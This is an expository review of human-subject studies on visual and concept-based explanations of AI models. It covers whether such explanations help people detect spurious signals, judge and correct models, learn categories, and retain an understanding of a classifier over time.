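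This task was much easier than judging the invented animals. Participants had one known artefact to check instead of five attributes to weigh, and a border doesn't overlap the object in the picture. CRP also showed the channels that mattered most to the model's decision, whereas the concepts shown for the animals were only weakly related to the decision. The study compared CRP with heatmaps, not with sorted examples. Pictures with and without borders, shown with the model's answers, might have revealed the problem just as well, but no group saw them.

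### Problems that nobody has mentioned

An engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know which spurious signals it might rely on. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much this matters by telling only some participants about possible spurious signals. About half of their 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before, so the group was more expert than in most of these studies.

The researchers added a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the model now assigned to the signal's class. They called a model biased if this share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

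Participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A control group saw only predictions. The other groups saw heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or concept scores like those Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used to test whether stripes affect a model's predictions of zebras. The table gives the median ratings.

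| What participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Biased model, not warned | Biased model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective when the signal is unknown, but the median ratings suggest a slightly milder conclusion. People who had no warning but saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the biased model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The people who saw explanations may have noticed that something was wrong without being sure enough to reject the model.

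The rating also depends on both whether people notice a problem and whether they care about it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about attributes instead. Medians from groups this size can also be erratic. For example, among people who had a warning but no explanation, the biased model got a higher rating than the normal one.

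Concept scores are limited when the problem is unknown, because someone has to think of a concept and collect pictures of it before testing for it. An engineer who hasn't thought of hospital tags, for example, won't test whether a model relies on them. Methods that extract concepts automatically don't require anyone to collect these pictures. Adebayo and colleagues think that one such method, ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups them, could find a tag but would miss a blurred background.

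Heatmaps have a different weakness because they can highlight a spurious signal that the model doesn't use. The researchers compared them with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the spurious signal, using a similarity score on which two unrelated images score close to 0. For dog pictures with a tag, SmoothGrad heatmaps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. Seeing the tag highlighted is therefore almost no evidence that the model uses it. This may help explain why people in the border experiment found it harder to tell when the model wasn't using the border than when it was.

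*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful view of some explanation methods and proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it could reveal an unknown signal. Such a score can show whether an explanation contains the evidence, but people may not act on that evidence. Most of the unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not act on the evidence they had.

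### Judging a model by its concepts

People also use explanations to judge how good a model is, and they may prefer the wrong explanations. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 novices recruited through a German university to evaluate an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI was simulated. Müller chose its decisions and assembled the explanations by hand so that she could control exactly how the explanations differed.

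Participants saw a photograph with the people in it highlighted, the AI's decision, and five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had detected there. They rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant judged 60 photographs. For every type of scene, the AI's decision was "dangerous" half the time and "safe" the other half. Ratings have no chance level, but those given with irrelevant concepts served as a lower baseline.

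| Concept type | Snippets for a person walking on the tracks | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated an AI that grouped together everyone on the tracks, whatever they were doing, lower than one with precise concepts and about the same as one that consistently got the action wrong. Müller had expected the generalisations to do as well as the precise concepts, and they do seem to have captured what makes the scene dangerous. Participants gave much lower ratings when the snippets lost the relation to the tracks, so they weren't simply ignoring the pictures.

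One possible reason is that participants didn't notice the actions, which they mentioned in fewer than 40% of their descriptions of the imprecise concepts. But when they commented on how varied the snippets were, they nearly always meant it as a criticism. They may have assumed that the AI was supposed to find the most similar pictures possible, and rated it on that basis. Even the snippets for the precise concepts varied in clothing, age and weather, which may already have been as much variety as people wanted.

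This preference is a problem when choosing natural examples for a stripes unit. Viewers who behave like Müller's participants would rate a set of three zebras above a set with a zebra, a deckchair and a pedestrian crossing. Asking people which explanations they like could therefore favour sets that suggest too narrow a concept, such as zebras rather than stripes.

Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. On average, they gave the AI 44 to 51 points when they agreed but its concepts were irrelevant, and only 33 to 41 points when they disagreed but its concepts were precise. A correct answer for a bad reason, which a biased model often gives, received higher ratings than a wrong answer with a good explanation.

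The study does not show how people would respond to the messier concepts of a real system. The participants were also novices, whereas professional train drivers pay more attention to what people near the tracks are doing. Müller suggests a short explanation of why generalising is useful might have changed the ratings.

### Examples that make mistakes visible

Similar-looking examples can also hide an error in a single prediction. A common explanation shows the training pictures from the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the new picture. If the network has mistaken a badly written 4 for a 7, this method tends to show unusual 7s that look like the 4, which makes the mistake seem reasonable.

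Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, choose typical members of the class instead. They construct a typical image P for each class by taking the median value of every pixel across its training pictures. They also find the regions that matter most for recognising the class. Each training picture N in the predicted class then gets a score:

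L = ρ · Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N − P is the difference between the picture and the typical image. Each mask Mᵢ keeps one important region and sets the rest to zero. The constant ρ is set to 1 by the researchers. The score is the sum of the squared differences that remain, and participants see the three pictures with the lowest scores.

The researchers tested 98 native English speakers on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong, so accepting them all would give 50% accuracy. Participants judged each prediction using three examples, chosen either by the new method or, in the baseline group, by ordinary similarity.

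The new examples raised the share of correct judgments from 65% to 70% and lowered the share of incorrect ones from 21% to 17%. The rest were presumably neutral ratings. People became more suspicious of wrong predictions but not of correct ones, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. Neither their trust in the system nor how helpful they found the examples changed significantly.

The gain is small, and because every group saw examples, it's unclear how much either kind helped. The task also tests something narrower than understanding the model. A participant who sees three typical 7s learns what a 7 looks like and can reject a poor match without knowing why the network made the mistake. That may be enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer.

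### Agreement without accuracy

People often make the decision themselves and use the model as an adviser. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied this with concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a list of named concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and then calculate their answer from the estimates alone. Users can correct an estimate with a slider and immediately see whether the answer changes. In earlier research, replacing wrong estimates with the true values made such models more accurate, but a computer made the corrections.

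In the first of two studies, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten pictures and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model displayed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 70% of these pictures correctly, and the participants classified 78% correctly. No group worked without the model or without the concepts, so the study can't show whether either helped.

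When participants left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model in 72 of 88 cases (81.8%), well above its 70% accuracy. Furby and colleagues regard this as over-trust. When participants used the sliders to edit concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer in only 21 of 32 cases (65.6%). The researchers suggest that the sliders helped people see how far to trust the model. But 32 cases is a small sample, and participants chose which cases to edit, so they may have used the sliders because they already doubted the answer. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether they edited concepts (78.6%) or not (78.0%).

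The second study was larger, with 104 lay participants, and had proper comparison groups. The participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help. The model recognised concepts such as the total value of the player's cards and suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. With three possible moves, random choices would match any given answer about a third of the time. The researchers counted a move as correct if it followed a standard strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score. Half the groups had a model that was right 98.9% of the time in testing, and the other half had one that was right 81.3% of the time.

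| What participants saw | Agreement, accurate model | Correct moves, accurate model | Agreement, inaccurate model | Correct moves, inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 79.8% | 84.6% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Showing the concepts raised both agreement and accuracy. Both effects were only just statistically significant (p = 0.036 and 0.042), and the researchers ran several such tests, so the results need to be replicated. They are still the study's more favorable results for concept explanations.

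When people could edit the concepts, agreement was 86.7% for moves on which they had used the sliders and 77.1% for the rest, but accuracy did not rise significantly. Furby and colleagues warn that editing can make people trust a model too much.

However, some of the extra agreement may come from how the researchers measured it. Each time someone moved a slider, the model could give a new answer, and the researchers counted a match with any of its answers as agreement. Agreement was 76.7% with the model's original answer, no higher than when people didn't move the sliders, and 83.3% with its final answer. People might have changed their minds to match the model, but they might equally have moved the sliders until the model's answer matched their own, which would increase agreement without changing their trust in the model.

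Agreement is also a poor measure of trust because whether more of it is desirable depends on how good the model is. Players who always followed the accurate model would have made almost no mistakes, so the people who agreed with it 80% of the time trusted it too little. Always following the inaccurate model would have led to an error in about one move out of five, so players needed to know which of its suggestions to reject.

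The sliders often failed to help because correcting a concept did not reliably correct the answer. People generally made the concepts more accurate, except with the accurate blackjack model, where there was little to correct. But the models' answers mostly stayed as good as before or got worse, and clearly improved only for the inaccurate blackjack model. In the skin study, only 14 of 93 edits changed the diagnosis. The models evidently gave some concepts much less weight than people expected, and because a list of concept names doesn't show those weights, people had to discover them by trial and error. More than half of the blackjack players who had sliders never used them.

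## Whether people keep what a model's explanations teach them

The doctors and blackjack players could see the model's concepts while they made each decision, so their scores don't show what they would have known without the concepts. To find out what people have learned, an experimenter has to take the explanation away and test them on new cases.

The experimenter also has to decide what people were supposed to learn. Someone who studies a bird classifier's heatmaps may learn to tell two species apart. This is knowledge about the world, and the experimenter can measure it by comparing the person's answers with the true species. The person may also learn about the model, for example that it relies on the beak and makes mistakes when a leaf covers it. Measuring that requires comparing their answers with the classifier's. The two scores can differ only if the test includes pictures that the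 classifier gets wrong.

Researchers who use a model's explanations for teaching have mostly measured what people learn about the world rather than about the model. Their experiments still show whether people can use what they learned when they no longer see the explanations.

### Choosing pictures to teach with

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), describes a program called EXPLAIN that plans a lesson of 20 pictures. It assumes that a learner follows one rule at a time, keeps it while it gives the right answers, and otherwise switches to another rule that has done better so far. Whenever a rule h gets a picture x wrong, the program multiplies the rule's probability by

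1 / (1 + e^(−α · h(x) · y))

Here h(x) is the rule's score for the picture, and y is 1 if the picture belongs to the class and −1 if it doesn't. The constant α represents how consistently learners follow their current rule, and the researchers set it to 0.5. If a rule gives a Monarch butterfly a score of −2 for "Monarch", the program multiplies that rule's probability by 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

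The program adds the picture that would most reduce the learner's expected errors, then searches for the next one. It favours typical members of a class, because an earlier method without this preference tended to choose unusual ones. It also favours pictures with clear heatmaps, in which most pixels are either fully highlighted or not at all. The heatmaps come from a small convolutional network and show its evidence for the correct class.

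Mac Aodha and colleagues tested the lessons on Mechanical Turk, with about 40 people in each group. The categories were five butterfly species, three retinal conditions and three handwritten Chinese characters. Learners guessed the category of each picture and then saw the right answer. The heatmap groups also saw a heatmap flash on and off over the picture every half second. Everyone then classified 20 new pictures without heatmaps or feedback.

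| Lesson | Butterflies (chance: 20%) | Retinal scans (chance: 33%) | Chinese characters (chance: 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random pictures with heatmaps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Pictures chosen by the earlier method | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN (chosen pictures with heatmaps) | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence about explanations, because those lessons differed only in whether they included heatmaps. Heatmaps raised accuracy by about 12 points for the retinal scans and the characters. They raised it by only two points for butterflies, which could easily be due to chance.

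EXPLAIN did badly on the Chinese characters. Its fourth picture showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners got it wrong. Every learner saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group. The researchers then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, measured similarity from these groupings, and scored the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. With these changes, accuracy rose to 65.4%. Like the Bayesian account of learning from examples, the program can predict what people will conclude only if it uses a realistic measure of what they find similar.

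The researchers scored answers against the true categories, so the study measured what people learned about the world. They had also removed the training pictures that even the best rule got wrong. Learners therefore had little chance to discover when the network makes mistakes.

### Showing what would have to change

A heatmap for a crested auklet might highlight its neck and coloured beak, but a red-faced cormorant has similar features. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked for the regions that would have to change for a classifier to choose the other species. They used VGG-16, an older network that correctly identified 79.4% of birds in a collection of 200 species.

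One of the network's layers divides each photograph into a grid of 49 cells and represents each cell by 512 numbers. The method replaces cells from one bird with cells from the other:

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here f(I) and f(I′) are the grids for the two photographs, and P rearranges the cells of the second. The list a contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ means multiplying cell by cell. The program tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the other species, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. This took an average of 5.3 swaps for similar species and 7.4 for species paired at random.

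Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning used the explanations to learn to tell apart pairs of bird species, labelled "Alpha" and "Bravo". In each session, a student classified nine training birds with an example of each species in view, then five new birds from memory. Guessing would be right half the time. After a wrong answer in training, one version of the lesson highlighted the regions to swap, another showed a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the baseline showed only that the answer was wrong.

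In a study by Goyal and colleagues, students correctly identified 78.8% of test birds after seeing counterfactual explanations, 74.3% after heatmaps and 71.1% after no explanation. The researchers were 87% confident that counterfactuals beat no explanation, which is below the conventional 95%. They were only 51% confident that counterfactuals beat heatmaps, so the study gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other. The design may also have understated the benefit of both kinds of explanation, because students saw them only after making mistakes.

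In a follow-up, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual ones. This gain was larger than the students', but each person did only five sessions.

*SCOUT* (2020) adapted this experiment for another kind of counterfactual explanation. It showed learners only the important regions during training, so they could not use clues from the rest of the bird. These learners, who were not experts, then classified birds without visual aids and got 95% right. Learners who had seen randomly chosen regions scored 60%, and those who had seen whole birds scored 77%. The whole-bird group is the fairer baseline, because random regions could have hidden the parts people needed to see.

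### Exaggerating a category and then fading the help

These explanations mark where to look. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, altered the training pictures themselves so that the features of each category stood out, and gradually withdrew this help. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to mislead it. Changes that affect the output of a network trained in this way tend to be meaningful to people as well.
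2. Rank the training pictures in each category by the network's logit for the correct answer. A low logit indicates a difficult picture. In a separate test with 16 kinds of animal, people made more mistakes on pictures with lower logits.
3. Enhance the pictures. This resembles feature visualization, but it starts from a photograph and limits the total change.
4. Fade the help over eight blocks of 16 trials. The first block uses only the easiest 10% of pictures, with the strongest enhancement. Each later block admits harder pictures and halves the enhancement, until the last two blocks use unaltered pictures of any difficulty.
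5. Test people on 40 new, unaltered pictures chosen at random, without feedback.

For the enhancement, the program adds to the picture x the change δ that maximises

L_true(x + δ) − average of L_other(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ no larger than ε

L_true is the logit for the correct category, and L_other is the logit for each of the others. The limit ε starts at 8 and falls to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 before reaching zero. For one species of moth, enhancement enlarged the spots on the wings.

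The researchers recruited online participants and usually assigned about 30 to each group. The tasks were to tell apart four species of moth in ordinary photographs, four kinds of skin lesion in dermoscopy images (magnified pictures of skin), and benign and precancerous colon tissue in histology images (microscope pictures of tissue). Made-up category names kept people from using what they already knew. The control groups did the same number of trials with random, unaltered pictures.

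Talbot and colleagues report gains of 57.6% for moths, 72.3% for skin lesions and 33.1% for colon tissue, all statistically significant. These percentages are increases in the margin above chance, so they can sound larger than they are. For skin lesions, chance was 25% and accuracy rose from 38% to 47%, so the 72.3% gain amounts to nine percentage points. For moths, accuracy rose by 13 points.

Training was also 20% shorter for moths, 23% for skin lesions and 22% for colon tissue. Moth training, for instance, took 11.1 minutes instead of 14.0. Training was shorter because people finished the same 128 trials faster.

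Other groups received only part of the method, or received the same help in a shuffled order.

| Training | Moths (chance: 25%) | Skin lesions (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced pictures, with fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier pictures, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| Easier pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Full method | 60% | 47% |

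Enhancement worked better when it faded. Starting with the easier pictures did not seem to matter, since people learned at least as much when those pictures came in random order. The full method did not make people significantly more accurate than fading enhancement alone or easier pictures in random order alone, but it was faster than either.

Enhancement can also make a category look too uniform. Strongly enhanced images of benign moles tended to become smooth blobs, which helps people distinguish them from melanomas but hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin pictures came from people with pale skin, so what learners pick up might not apply well to patients with darker skin.

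L-WISE is good evidence that a network can help people learn something they can use without the network's help, at least for a few minutes. But the participants learned about moths, skin and tissue, and the researchers never asked them to predict the network's answers. If the network had relied on a printed hospital tag, the method would presumably have made the tag more conspicuous. Learners might then have copied the network's mistake without realising it.

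### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

People can learn useful things from a model even when nobody knows the right answer. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts behind AlphaZero's moves that people did not already use, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

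To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They recorded the network's activations z⁺ along the chosen line and z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a direction v in those activations that solved

minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The first part keeps the direction simple by making most of its entries zero. The second requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

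They next tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained it on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A further filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games clearly enough.

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept, so the puzzles served much like a unit's natural examples. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives each player's results.

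| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last two gains as 16 and 6.) Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

All four players improved, but the study had no control group that attempted both sets of puzzles either without seeing AlphaZero's solutions or after studying unrelated positions. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, but there were so few that one set could have been easier by chance. They also acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. They did control for this kind of effect with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated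 a concept than from random ones.

The scores also don't separate the two kinds of learning. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the puzzles tested whether players could predict the model. But AlphaZero's moves are usually excellent, so a grandmaster who found the best move by ordinary analysis would have scored just as well.

We can infer little about lay users from these players' success. World champions can follow a long sequence of moves and know what a strong player would normally do, so they can see what is unusual about AlphaZero's choice. Chess players also routinely learn from puzzles. A layperson looking at nine photographs has no comparable knowledge of how image classifiers usually behave. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess could learn these concepts, and they note that others might need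 different teaching methods.

### Learning about an image model

Evidence about lay users and image models comes from forward simulation. In Colin and colleagues' leaf task, for example, people studied heatmaps and then predicted a classifier's answers for new leaves without heatmaps. *VisionLogic* (2025) repeated this procedure with a new concept method, using images of otters and beavers because the leaf images were no longer available.

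The method selects a small set of features that is enough to reproduce the model's answer. To find what activates a feature, it blurs parts of the picture until the feature switches off, then draws a box around the part responsible. The study recruited 531 people online and analysed the answers of the 465 who passed its checks, with 18 to 45 in each group. The table shows the average share of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly across three rounds. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

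| Training | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

People predicted the husky classifier better with VisionLogic than with no explanation, a statistically significant difference. For otters and beavers, VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation. As in the earlier studies, no method helped with the foxes.

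The result for CRAFT is more surprising. Fel and colleagues had found that people who studied CRAFT's concepts correctly predicted 94.5% of a husky classifier's answers, but in the new study, people who studied CRAFT's concepts did worse than people without explanations. The new study showed every method's concepts as boxes drawn on the pictures, whereas the earlier one showed crops and heatmaps. The photographs and participants also differed. CRAFT's benefit may therefore depend heavily on how researchers present its concepts, and the original result is less certain than it seemed.

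In both experiments, people could look back at their training examples during the test, so the scores don't measure what they remember. The whole VisionLogic questionnaire took about ten minutes.

*I-CEE* (2023) also tested people's predictions on new pictures. Participants studied 20 explanations of a classifier for birds or road signs, then answered 15 questions about which label it would give. The comparison group received explanations chosen by a different method, so the experiment can show which method was better but not whether either was better than giving no explanations.

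### What a test of lasting understanding would need

Psychologists distinguish transfer, applying what one has learned to something new, from retention, still being able to use it later. The teaching experiments measured transfer to new pictures, but only immediately after the lesson. A test of lasting understanding of a model would need lay participants, a delay, new images, no explanations on the screen and a comparison group that never saw explanations. No published study of visual explanations appears to meet all five conditions. VisionLogic comes closest, but it tested participants without a delay and with the training examples still in view.

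The delay matters because people may do better while they have help but retain little once it is gone. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a paper about people who use AI to check whether evidence supports a claim, describes a month-long study in which dialogues with an AI improved people's judgments at the time, but their accuracy without the AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the decline can't be attributed to the AI. It also measured how well people judged claims, not how well they understood a model.

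Researchers have measured memory for other kinds of explanation. *Incremental XAI* (2024) treats recall as a separate outcome and tries to make explanations of predicted house prices easier to remember. It gives one set of factors for typical houses and describes larger houses by how their factors differ. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) asked people to name the factors behind an AI's risk estimate and, separately, to say whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. Someone learning about an image classifier might likewise remember that stripes matter but forget which answer they favour.

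In a more hopeful study, *Tell me more?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues taught people how a music recommender worked and found that they quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, describes a recommender study in which some people's mental models became more accurate between the first and fifth days and others became less accurate. However, if people keep using a system between two tests, the second test measures practice as well as memory.

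The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with the husky classifier. Everyone would study the same photographs with the model's answers, but only half would also see explanations. Some people from each group would take the test immediately and the others a week later, because taking the first test would itself be practice for the second. As in the original task, the model would be wrong about half the test pictures. The share of the benefit that lasts would be

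(E_later − B_later) / (E_now − B_now)

Let E be the accuracy of people who had explanations and B the accuracy of people who did not, so the benefit of explanations is E − B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups score 82% and 62% immediately, and 72% and 60% a week later. The benefit has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so 60% of it remains. This calculation makes sense only if the explanations clearly helped at first, which rules out tasks like the one with the foxes.

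*Transferable XAI* (2026) warns that people who understand one AI may wrongly apply that understanding to a related one. Someone who remembers that the husky classifier relied on snow might expect the same of its replacement, even if the developers had removed that bias. Experimenters could also test for this by telling participants that the model has changed, showing them a few of the new model's answers, and seeing whether their predictions change.
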